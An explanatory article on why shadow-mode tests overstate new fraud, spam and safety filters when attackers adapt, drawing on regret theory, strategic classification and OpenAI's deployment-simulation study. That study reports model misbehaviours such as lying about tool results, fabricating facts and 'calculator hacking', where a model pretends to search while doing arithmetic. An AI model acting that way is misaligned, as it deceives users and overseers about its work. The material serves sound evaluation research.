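### How a gain of 12 points becomes 1

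The invented payment company's incumbent catches 80% of frauds, and its candidate would catch 92%. Suppose that thieves who had adapted to neither filter would have lost 91% of their attempts to the incumbent and 92% to the candidate. Suppose also that full adaptation to either filter costs it 11 points, and that what works against one doesn't work against the other:

| | Thieves adapted to neither | Thieves adapted to the incumbent | Thieves adapted to the candidate |
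|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Candidate catches | 92% | 92% | 81% |

The shadow run takes place under the conditions in the middle column, where the candidate leads by 12 points. Some time after launch, the last column will apply, and the company will catch 81% of frauds. If it had kept the incumbent, it would still be catching 80%. The lasting gain is therefore 1 point, or 3 more frauds caught a day, rather than the 36 implied by the shadow run. The other 11 points came from fraudsters' unfamiliarity with the candidate, an advantage the incumbent also had when it was new.

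The lasting gain is the shadow gain minus the performance the candidate loses when people adapt to it. If that loss were 5 points, the company would keep a gain of 7, and if it were 15, the company would end up 3 points worse off.

According to the table, if the company launches the candidate and later runs the old filter in shadow mode, the old filter will score 91% and the candidate 81%. A company that trusted shadow scores could keep swapping the two filters and report a gain of at least 10 points each time.

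Part of each gain would be real, because thieves need time to adapt. If the candidate loses its 11 points evenly over eight weeks, it catches an average of 86.5% of frauds in that period and stops about 1,090 more than the incumbent would have. That may well pay for the launch. But the claim that the candidate will stop at least 88% of frauds over three months would still be false, because the average over 13 weeks is only about 84%. The claim would hold only if thieves took at least about 18 weeks to adapt fully.

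### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found the same problem in the theory of repeated decisions, where a player picks an action in each round, suffers a loss and uses the result to choose the next action. The player's *regret* is how much more it lost than the best fixed alternative would have. The problem is working out what that alternative would have lost.

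Let Xₜ be the player's action in round t, and let fₜ be the loss in that round, which may depend on everything the player has done so far. For a fixed alternative y, summing over all rounds:

- ordinary regret = Σ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]
- policy regret = Σ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y, y) ]

Both formulas average over any randomness in the player's choices and use whichever y gives the largest result. They agree when the adversary is oblivious, because the player's past actions don't affect what it does. When the adversary is adaptive, ordinary regret describes a situation in which the adversary reacts to the player's real history while the player, as Arora and colleagues put it, "somehow manages to secretly play" something else. They object that this isn't feasible and that nobody should care about the comparison.

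A shadow run creates almost exactly that situation, because the thieves react to the incumbent's decisions and cannot see the candidate's. If the loss is the percentage of frauds missed, the daily ordinary regret of keeping the incumbent is 20 − 8, or 12 percentage points. Once thieves have had time to adapt, the policy regret is 20 − 19, or 1 percentage point.

Ordinary regret can also be too low. Arora and colleagues describe a player who finds an action that provokes the adversary into inflicting the maximum loss whatever the player does next. The player keeps choosing that action and has almost no ordinary regret, because every alternative would have lost just as much. An incumbent filter that provoked such attacks would look impossible to improve on in a shadow run, even though the company might never have faced them if it had used another filter from the start.

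*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) includes a small game in which the error persists however long the shadow run lasts. If a player's previous two actions were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns nothing. A player who always plays A earns ½ per round, while a shadow run of B would score 1 per round, an apparent gain of ½ each time. But a player who actually switches to B and stays with it earns 1 in the first round, 0 in the second and ½ in every round after that, so from the second round on its total is the same as if it had kept playing A.

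The same paper also shows that if both sides use learning methods that barely react to the other's last few moves, a player with low ordinary regret has low policy regret too. Several common learning algorithms meet this condition. But the theorem covers only changes to the last few rounds, with the earlier history held fixed, so it doesn't apply to thieves who have had months to study a new filter.

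### How long the candidate has to stay in force

A live test of the candidate can go wrong in the same way if it ends before the thieves have reacted. In the worst case, no test is long enough. Arora and colleagues prove that no method of choosing actions can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary, and the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Pick any action that the player might choose first, and call its probability p.
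2. The adversary inflicts no loss in the first round.
3. If the player opened with that action, the adversary inflicts a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise it never inflicts any.
4. Over T rounds the player expects to lose about pT, while a player who had stuck to any other action would have lost nothing.

The ordinary regret is zero, because nothing the player does after the first round matters. An adversary of this kind would be a criminal gang that found a company easy to rob on its first day and kept targeting it from then on. No later experiment could show what would have happened with a better filter on day one.

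Most attackers probably don't hold on to the past like that, and the theory becomes more useful if their memory is limited. An adversary has a memory of m rounds if the loss depends only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues then divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The player keeps one action in force for a whole batch and judges it by its average loss. If R(J) is the ordinary regret that the learning method guarantees over J rounds, then:

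policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term grows with longer batches because the player makes fewer decisions and learns more slowly. The second term shrinks with longer batches and accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous action. The last covers the rounds left over after the last full batch. With a suitable batch length and a fixed set of actions, policy regret grows like T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

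If the player knows m, it can do better by ignoring the first m rounds of each batch. For an evaluator, this means the candidate has to stay in force for longer than the attackers' memory, and only the results after that period show how it will do. Suppose that thieves take 14 days to notice the invented candidate and then adapt all at once:

| Length of the live test | Average catch rate | Catch rate after dropping the first 14 days |
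|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 92% | No data |
| 14 days | 92% | No data |
| 28 days | 86.5% | 81% |
| 56 days | 83.8% | 81% |

The two-week test seems to confirm the shadow score perfectly. Alternating the filters weekly for half a year wouldn't help either, because the thieves would never face the candidate filter for more than seven days in a row.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to adversaries whose memory fades geometrically rather than ending on a particular day. If the old filter's influence on thieves halves every week, the candidate's catch rate is 86.5% after one week, 83.8% after two and 81.7% after four. The evaluator has to choose how much leftover influence to tolerate. To get within half a point of the final rate, she has to wait about five weeks.

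She also has to find out how long the memory is. Arora's algorithm suggests one approach. It keeps a single policy in force for each period, doubles the maximum length from one period to the next, and ends a period early if the data contradict the model that recommended the policy. A company could do the same with periods of one, two, four and eight weeks. If the catch rate at the end of the eight-week period matches the rate at the end of the four-week one, most of the reaction has probably happened. (This assumes the candidate decides enough payments for thieves to notice it, which depends on the traffic share.)

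A steady rate can still change later. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that limiting the adversary's memory isn't enough to guarantee low policy regret in games where the situation changes from step to step. The adversary's rule for responding must also stay the same over time, and a more skilled gang would change it. Even with a fixed rule and a memory of one round, regret in the worst case keeps growing until the player has had as many rounds as there are policies to choose from, because the response to one policy may reveal nothing about the response to another. Arora excludes such cases by assuming that similar policies provoke similar responses. If that holds for fraud, a long test of one filter helps predict how people will respond to a slightly adjusted version, but not necessarily to a new design.

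### What people can change, and at what cost

The theory of regret doesn't explain why an adversary responds as it does. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, fill this gap with a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant, who knows the rule, can change the input from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and his payoff is:

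f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises the Contestant's payoff by 2, so he changes his input only if the change itself lowers his payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants its decision on the changed input to match the correct label for the original one.

Their opening example is a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books in their homes, which works until parents start buying books. Suppose the number of books per household is spread evenly between 0 and 200, and the school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books. If each book costs 0.04, a family will buy up to 49 of them to get its child in.

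With a published cutoff of 50, nearly everyone gets in, including the quarter of pupils whom the school meant to reject. With a cutoff of 100, families who started with more than 50 books can afford to make up the difference, and the rest can't. The right cutoff is therefore the one that looks wrong on today's data:

| Cutoff | Accuracy in shadow mode | Accuracy after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 books | 100% | 75% |
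| 100 books | 75% | 100% |

In shadow mode, no family has bought books to qualify, so the stricter rule seems to reject a quarter of the pupils for no reason. An evaluator who ranks candidate systems by shadow score will therefore tend to reject those designed to withstand gaming. The stricter rule also costs some families money, because those with 50 to 100 books have to buy up to 50 more just to prove what was already true. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) argues that the rules this model recommends can place extreme burdens on others if people don't behave as it assumes.

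The best rule is easy to compute when costs have a simple form, as they do for books. Hardt and colleagues prove that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means computer scientists don't expect any fast method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding a rule that is better than all similar rules is also intractable, under a similar assumption. This does not stop an evaluator, who only has to compare two systems that already exist.

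Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They estimated roughly how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features of a review, and let simulated spammers respond to each filter. Their filter was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers changed little and the assumed losses were somewhat wrong. The reviews were real, but the simulated spammers followed the same kind of assumptions about losses that the filter was built on, so the experiment can't show how real spammers would have behaved.

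### How real people reacted

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how 1,557 people in Kenya reacted to being scored on their phone use. An app similar to those that lenders use to score borrowers offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers also paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each one was to change. They used these estimates to build models that relied less on habits that were easy to fake.

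When participants learned how the decision rule worked, standard models lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance, while models that accounted for how hard it is to change each behavior lost about 8%. A lender that had tested both types in shadow mode would have seen neither drop, because people have no reason to change their phone habits for a rule that doesn't affect whether they get a loan.

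These participants were amateurs, and many adapted badly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* reports that their responses varied widely even when they could see the rule, and that people who couldn't see it often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Assuming full adaptation, as in the table of catch rates, is therefore pessimistic for ordinary people. It is less so for professionals, because thieves who guess badly go out of business and successful ones can sell what they know.

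Instagram provides better evidence about professional evaders. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven and colleagues (2018) studied services that sell likes and followers. One had about a million customers over 90 days and, by the researchers' estimate, took in over $800,000 a month. For a six-week experiment in 2017, they divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. Instagram immediately blocked activity above a threshold in one group, let new follows through but removed them a day later in another, and used a third group as a control.

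The services immediately changed their behaviour to get around the visible blocking. The researchers had expected this, and describe an immediate block as an "oracle" that shows a service which actions Instagram can detect. A shadow run of the same rule would have counted all the activity above the threshold and predicted that blocking would remove it, even though the services were only that active because nobody was stopping them.

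Attackers react faster when they see the results of their attempts sooner. A blocked payment or follow is visible within seconds, so attackers can learn a lot in a day. Someone who pads an insurance claim may wait weeks for a decision, so a test of a claims filter would need to last correspondingly longer.

In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming sometimes helped the evaluator by improving predictions, because the people the rule was meant to select could change their behaviour more easily than others could. The simulations give less support to the common practice of periodically retraining a model to keep up with gaming, since the repeated updates could converge slowly or never.

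### When a stronger filter drives attackers away

Attackers who can't get round a new filter may give up, and then shadow mode understates the filter's value. In the strategic-classification game, for example, a Contestant stays where he is if his cost of moving is 2 or more. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models money launderers similarly. In each period, they see which transactions the authorities have frozen so far, then choose what to do next by weighing the money they expect to launder against the chance of detection times its cost. A shadow model never freezes anything, so it can't affect the launderers' choices. The paper uses theory and synthetic data, and doesn't measure how real launderers respond.

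In the payment example, suppose stolen card details cost a thief £15 and a successful fraud brings in £100. Against the incumbent, 20% of attempts succeed, so he earns an average of £5 per attempt. Against a candidate that actually stops 92% of attempts, he loses an average of £7. But if he can learn to get 19% of his attempts through, he earns £4 and carries on. The break-even point is a catch rate of 85%, and a filter whose catch rate settles just above that may be worth far more than one whose rate settles just below.

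Suppose this time that nobody finds a way round the candidate and that 100 of the 300 daily attempts stop. Thieves have different costs, so they don't all give up together. If the remaining 200 are a typical mix, 8% of them, or 16 a day, get through. The incumbent missed 60 a day, so the candidate prevents 44 successful frauds a day. The shadow run predicted that the candidate would miss 24 and so prevent 36.

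The thieves who give up may not be typical, however. If the candidate would have caught all 100 of the attempts that stop, 24 frauds still get through, but out of 200 attempts instead of 300, so the catch rate falls from 92% to 88%. A manager who watches only the catch rate will record a negative feedback gap, even though no more fraud gets through than predicted and the company faces 100 fewer attacks a day. Deterrence is therefore easier to see in the number or value of successful frauds than in the catch rate.

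Some of those thieves will have moved to another payment company, so the public may benefit less than this company does. Ni and colleagues also point out that freezing an account removes it from the network that investigators observe, which leaves them with less to learn from later.

### Many attempts by one attacker

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

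| Attempts | 2% chance per attempt | 1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |

A filter that stops 98% of attempts lets through 64% of attackers willing to try 50 times. Halving the filter's pass rate lowers that share to 39%. Keeping the original filter and locking people out after three attempts lowers it to 6%, provided the company can tell that the attempts come from the same person.

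Shadow logs don't show how often attackers would retry against the candidate, because attackers respond only to the live system's refusals. The incumbent lets through 48 frauds a day that the candidate would block. Those attackers succeeded and had no reason to try again, so the log contains one attempt from each. After launch, the candidate will refuse them. If each then tries five more times with an 8% chance of success per attempt, about 16 of the 48 will get through. That would reduce the daily gain from 36 to about 20, even before attackers learn anything about the new filter.

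Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same payment every time, so resubmitting a refused payment achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. The evaluator should therefore count how many attackers succeed within a given number of attempts, as well as how many attempts succeed. She can get the first figure for the incumbent from its live records, but to get it for the candidate, she needs someone to attack it.

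### Testing against attackers who learn

Before the launch, the company can hire people to try to evade the filter, using an isolated copy that doesn't affect real payments. Testing with one team and one method would only show how the filter performs against that team. It is more useful to compare attackers with different levels of knowledge about the filter.

Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage*, provide a well-documented model for such a test, though their subject is privacy. Smart home devices encrypt their messages, but an eavesdropper can often identify a device from the size and timing of its traffic. The researchers built a defence that disguises this traffic and varies the disguise with circumstances, and compared it with simpler defences such as a single fixed disguise. They used several kinds of attacker:

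- attackers trained only on undisguised traffic, who had never met the defence
- attackers trained from scratch on traffic that the particular defence had disguised
- attackers who started without that experience and received disguised traffic in stages.

Each defence faced its own freshly trained attackers, so none benefited from being less familiar than its rivals. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over device types, and lower is better for the defence:

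| Data set | Varying defence, unprepared attackers | Fixed defence, unprepared attackers | Varying defence, trained attackers | Fixed defence, trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.796 | 0.844 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.687 | 0.665 | 0.791 | 0.823 |
| UNSW | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.834 | 0.792 |

On the first data set, the varying defence has a clear lead until the attackers train against it, and then the lead disappears. The trained attackers score slightly higher than the 0.917 that attackers reached with no defence. On the second data set, the fixed defence looks slightly better against unprepared attackers and worse against trained ones. Some of these differences may be noise, because the first and third data sets contain only five and four separate days of test traffic. Even so, the results against unprepared attackers (left columns) were not enough to predict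 the results against trained ones (right columns).

Training attackers in stages showed how fast protection wears off. On CIC-IoT-2022, the scores of two types of attacker rose from 0.821 to 0.898 after about a third of the available training traffic and improved little after that. On UNSW, they gained only 0.014 in total. A new random version of the varying defence gave essentially no extra protection against attackers who had trained on an earlier version, because they had already learned the pattern behind the random choices.

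For a fraud filter, an evaluator could use four grades of attacker:

1. *Fixed* attackers use a set of attacks that somebody assembled without reference to either filter.
2. *Informed* attackers receive a description of the filter they are facing, but can't practise on it.
3. *Retrained* attackers practise on a copy of the filter and see which attempts it blocks.
4. *Attackers updated in rounds* practise, wait for the defenders to repair what they found, and practise again.

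In the invented example, the results might look like this:

| Attackers | Incumbent catches | Candidate catches | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real thieves in the shadow run | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Fixed | 91% | 92% | 1 point |
| Informed | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| Retrained | 83% | 85% | 2 points |
| Updated in rounds | 80% | 81% | 1 point |

The comparison is fair only if both filters face attackers of similar skill, with the same number of hours and practice attempts and equally detailed descriptions of the filter. If the team spends two weeks on the new filter and two days on the old one, the new one will look weak. A shadow run instead favors the new filter, because real thieves have spent years on the old one and no time on the new one. People also improve with practice, so half the team should start with the old filter and half with the new one.

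Evaluators should report results at several levels of attacker effort. If attackers' success against the candidate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure overstates how well the candidate resists evasion, and the evaluator should extend the test for both filters or report that it ended early.

Testers' failure to break a filter is weaker evidence of its security than it seems. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker with 50 tries at 3% would succeed 78% of the time. Hired testers may also be less patient or less inventive than people who make a living from fraud. The difference between two filters' catch rates is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because a weak team of testers inflates both.

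### Filters for language models

Companies that offer language models often put a filter in front of them to block requests for dangerous help. The filter can fail by refusing harmless requests or by letting harmful ones through. Shadow traffic is good for measuring the first failure but poor for measuring the second.

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, and its current filter wrongly flags 3,000 harmless ones. A candidate filter in shadow mode flags 1,038, and reviewers find that 1,000 of them are harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Chance alone would shift that count by only about 60 in either direction. Most of the people who wrote those harmless messages weren't trying to evade the filter, so they will write much the same messages after launch. Some will rephrase a request after a refusal and trigger the filter again, which could raise the count somewhat.

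The other 38 flagged messages were among the 40 real attacks that the reviewers know about. These figures don't establish that the candidate stops 95% of attacks, because the senders were trying to evade the incumbent, and there may have been other attacks that neither the filters nor the reviewers recognised. Even if 95% were correct, someone with 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Worae and colleagues note that earlier studies in their field found that retrained attackers can substantially weaken lightweight defences.

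Combining missed attacks and false alarms into one accuracy figure can hide a filter's failure to catch any attacks. If 40 of a million messages are attacks, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.996% accurate.

The evaluator has to consider the two measurements together, because any filter can resist more attacks by refusing more requests. The evaluator can use the shadow traffic to set both filters to the same false-alarm rate, say 0.1%, and then give the graded attackers equal time with each. If the candidate holds up better at that setting, it is the stronger filter against those attackers. If the two hold up equally well, the company may prefer to launch the candidate at its original setting, where it annoys 2,000 fewer people a day, but it should first check that the candidate is no easier to beat at that setting than the filter it replaces.

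## Comparing earlier forecasts with results after launch

A company that has launched systems before can compare its earlier forecasts from shadow runs, simulators and hired attackers with what happened after launch. If its shadow scores have overstated the live catch rate by about 10 points every time, a manager should expect a similar gap at the next launch, even if nobody knows why.

### Keeping a record

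Before launch, the evaluator records her forecast as a number and fixes the details she'll need to measure the result later: which cases count, the dates, and the rule for deciding what is an error. She also records a simple baseline forecast, such as "the same as the last system", because a forecast within 10% of the actual result shows little skill if that result is the same as the last system's.

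After launch, the evaluator repeats the measurement on live cases. If the forecast was wrong, she can help explain why by running the same system on those cases in the software she used for the shadow run. Suppose the hypothetical payment company forecasts a 92% catch rate, but two months after launch it finds that its new filter catches 78%. The company releases a random sample of blocked payments to learn the outcomes it would otherwise miss. When the evaluator runs the same filter on the post-launch payments in the shadow-run software, it catches 81%.

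The shadow software caught 92% of the old frauds and 81% of the new ones, so 11 points of the error come from the change in payments. Those 11 points include the feedback gap and the effect of anything else that changed in those two months, such as a holiday season. The other 3 points come from differences between the shadow software and the live system. Perhaps the live filter sometimes runs out of time and lets a payment through, a fault engineers can fix.

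### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, built a record like this for ChatGPT. They work at OpenAI, and their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate write the next reply.
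3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grader, which is another language model with written instructions. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the candidate's real conversations.

As in a shadow run, nobody receives the candidate's replies, but its inputs are recorded rather than live. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and false claims to have finished a task, over three launches, which gave them 60 forecasts. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, but froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results.

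OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The researchers also checked whether the method could predict which misbehaviours would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three launches, the live rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

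This is a good result, but it rests on only 13 cases, and only four of them come from the frozen GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremist content, where it found no violations before or after. Nobody can know before a launch which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, forecasts from the simulation were right in 20 and those from the difficult prompts in 16.

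Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Live rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
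| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

That lazy assumption did well in general. The simulation beat it on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but not on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). If a forecast gives a misbehaviour probability p, and K of N live replies show it, the score is:

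−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. Because the score depends on actual counts, common misbehaviours can affect the average far more than rare ones. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, but these differences nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit. The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

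The researchers registered their original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The figures above come from the new forecasts. The original forecasts didn't significantly beat either rival method (p = 0.64 against predicting no change and 0.13 against predicting from the difficult prompts).

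The team later found two mistakes. One, a typing error, gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a worse forecast than it was. With the revised forecasts and both corrections, the simulation beats the difficult prompts at p = 0.047. Readers can check all this, but Williams and colleagues say the result isn't confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections.

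The simulation can also find problems nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of ordinary test material. OpenAI has kept using the method, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks for that model.

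### Where the errors came from

To split the error, Williams and colleagues made the same extra measurement as the evaluator at the payment company. Once GPT-5.4 was live, they had it regenerate replies in GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because they measure errors as ratios, the two parts multiply:

forecast / live rate = (forecast / replay) × (replay / live rate)

The forecast uses GPT-5.2's conversations and the replay uses GPT-5.4's, so the ratio of forecast to replay measures how much the conversations shifted. The ratio of replay to live rate measures how far the test environment differs from the real service. These two errors can cancel out. If the shift halves the forecast and a faulty environment doubles it, the forecast matches the live rate and the fault can go unnoticed.

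The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves real users, and say they have since fixed this.

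Tools are harder to test because a coding assistant may read files, run programs and send network requests, and an unreleased model could cause damage by doing so on live systems. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This error rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulating model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

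The factor of 2.5 is encouraging for shadow testing because it suggests that ordinary users talk to one GPT-5 model much as they talk to the next, so the feedback gap for single replies is moderate. Even old conversations with other models are somewhat useful. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Outside auditors could therefore use public data to make rough forecasts of their own.

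But the forecasts cover only one reply per conversation, and the old model's replies shaped the conversation up to that point. Early experiments with several turns didn't improve the estimates much. The data also leave out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The results don't show what would happen if a model had quite new abilities and people started using it differently.

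The method also does not test attackers who adapt to the new model, because anyone seeking forbidden help in the recordings was dealing with the old one. The live measurement ran from day 7 to day 21 after release, so it would miss tricks that took a month to spread.

### Why one good forecast is not enough

A company can't tell from one accurate launch forecast whether it can trust the next. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers what a team has to know before it launches changes based on offline evidence, meaning test scores from before any user sees the change.

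Schultzberg's example is a customer support chatbot. Offline, a language model judges whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The live outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without a human stepping in. He argues that to make a launch decision, the team needs to know whether changes that raise the offline score also raise the live outcome, which he calls *trial-level surrogacy*. Teams usually check whether the judge agrees with people about individual replies, which he considers the wrong check for this decision.

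The idea comes from medicine, where a blood test can predict which patients will survive but still be a poor guide to which drugs save lives. Similarly, customers who get more thorough replies may be happier on average, but a change that makes every reply longer may still drive customers away.

Each past change is one data point, consisting of its effect on the offline score and its effect on the live outcome. Having many users doesn't make up for having few changes. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes an experiment at the retailer OTTO with about 26.5 million impressions (recommendations shown to shoppers) but only five versions of the recommender. The versions that placed more of the relevant products in their top 20 got more clicks but a lower conversion rate, so an offline score that predicts one live outcome can predict the wrong direction for another.

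The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the next one. For example, prompt edits might tend to lower both the offline score and the live outcome by 3 points, while model swaps tend to raise both by 3, with the two effects unrelated within each kind. If the spread within each kind is 1 point, Schultzberg calculates that pooling the two kinds gives an R² of 0.81, meaning that a straight line through the offline effects explains 81% of the variation in live effects. Even with this high R², the offline score would not help a team choose which prompt edit to launch.

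### How noise hides a good forecast

Neither effect is known exactly. The offline test has a limited number of questions, and the A/B test has a limited number of users. In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects of past changes have a variance of 4, and noise adds 1. The true live effects have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. The true R² is 0.60, but a team that simply correlates its measurements gets:

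0.60 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.60 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

It may then give up on an offline test that is actually quite informative. The remedy is to subtract the noise from each variance before calculating R². Any decent A/B test reports a standard error, so the team knows roughly how much to subtract. The covariance between the two effects is about 0.465 and needs no correction, as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated:

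- without correction: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24
- with correction: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

The errors become correlated if the team calculates both effects from the same users' sessions. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the corrected estimate from 0.60 to 0.86. Shadow testing is prone to this problem because teams are tempted to score the candidate on the same traffic that supplies the live outcomes.

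Even when its assumptions hold, the correction needs a long record, and many teams don't have 200 comparable launches. With 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the estimate is still typically off by about 0.17.

### Ship, test or kill

With the corrected figures, a team can calculate how likely a new change is to do harm. Schultzberg assumes that true effects follow a bell curve in both measures. In his example, the average change raises the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of resolved problems by 0.05 points. If a new change raises the offline score by x points, then:

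predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance divided by the noisy offline variance, 0.465/5. True live effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. This gives the following chances of harm (counting a change with no effect as harmful):

| Change in offline score | Predicted live effect | Chance of harm | Decision |
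|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.00 points | 49% | Test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | Test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| +3 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |

A team that accepts a 10% risk can ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points offline, reject any that loses at least 3.02, and A/B test the rest. Under this rule, the team would ship 14% of changes, reject 6% and test 80%. Only about 5% of the shipped changes do harm, because most of them gain well over 2.94 points offline.

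The threshold depends on how good the team's ideas usually are. If the average change lowered the resolution rate by 0.05 points and everything else stayed the same, a change would need to gain about 4 points offline to ship. A more precise offline test lowers the threshold, to 2.36 points if the test's standard error is halved.

These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship, but in practice the team has to estimate it. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, the estimated rule broke the limit in 20% of cases with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400.

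The bell-curve assumption also matters. Schultzberg simulated a mix in which one change in five followed a different, weaker relationship. The estimate of R² was about right, but 26% of the shipped changes did harm, above the 10% limit. A biased judge can also mislead. If it recognises good replies from the new version 3 percentage points less often than those from the old one, a real gain of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25. Adding more test questions doesn't remove this bias.

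### Headlines and bank customers

Schultzberg tried the method on experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article on its readers. After he removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, 183 headline changes remained, each from a separate test. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was clicks.

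The corrected R² was 0.023. To ship a change at a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. The R² was low because clarity isn't what makes people click, a mismatch Schultzberg chose on purpose, and not because of noise, since both measurements were fairly precise. The example shows that the rule prevents shipping based on a useless offline score, but not how often it would allow shipping based on a sensible one.

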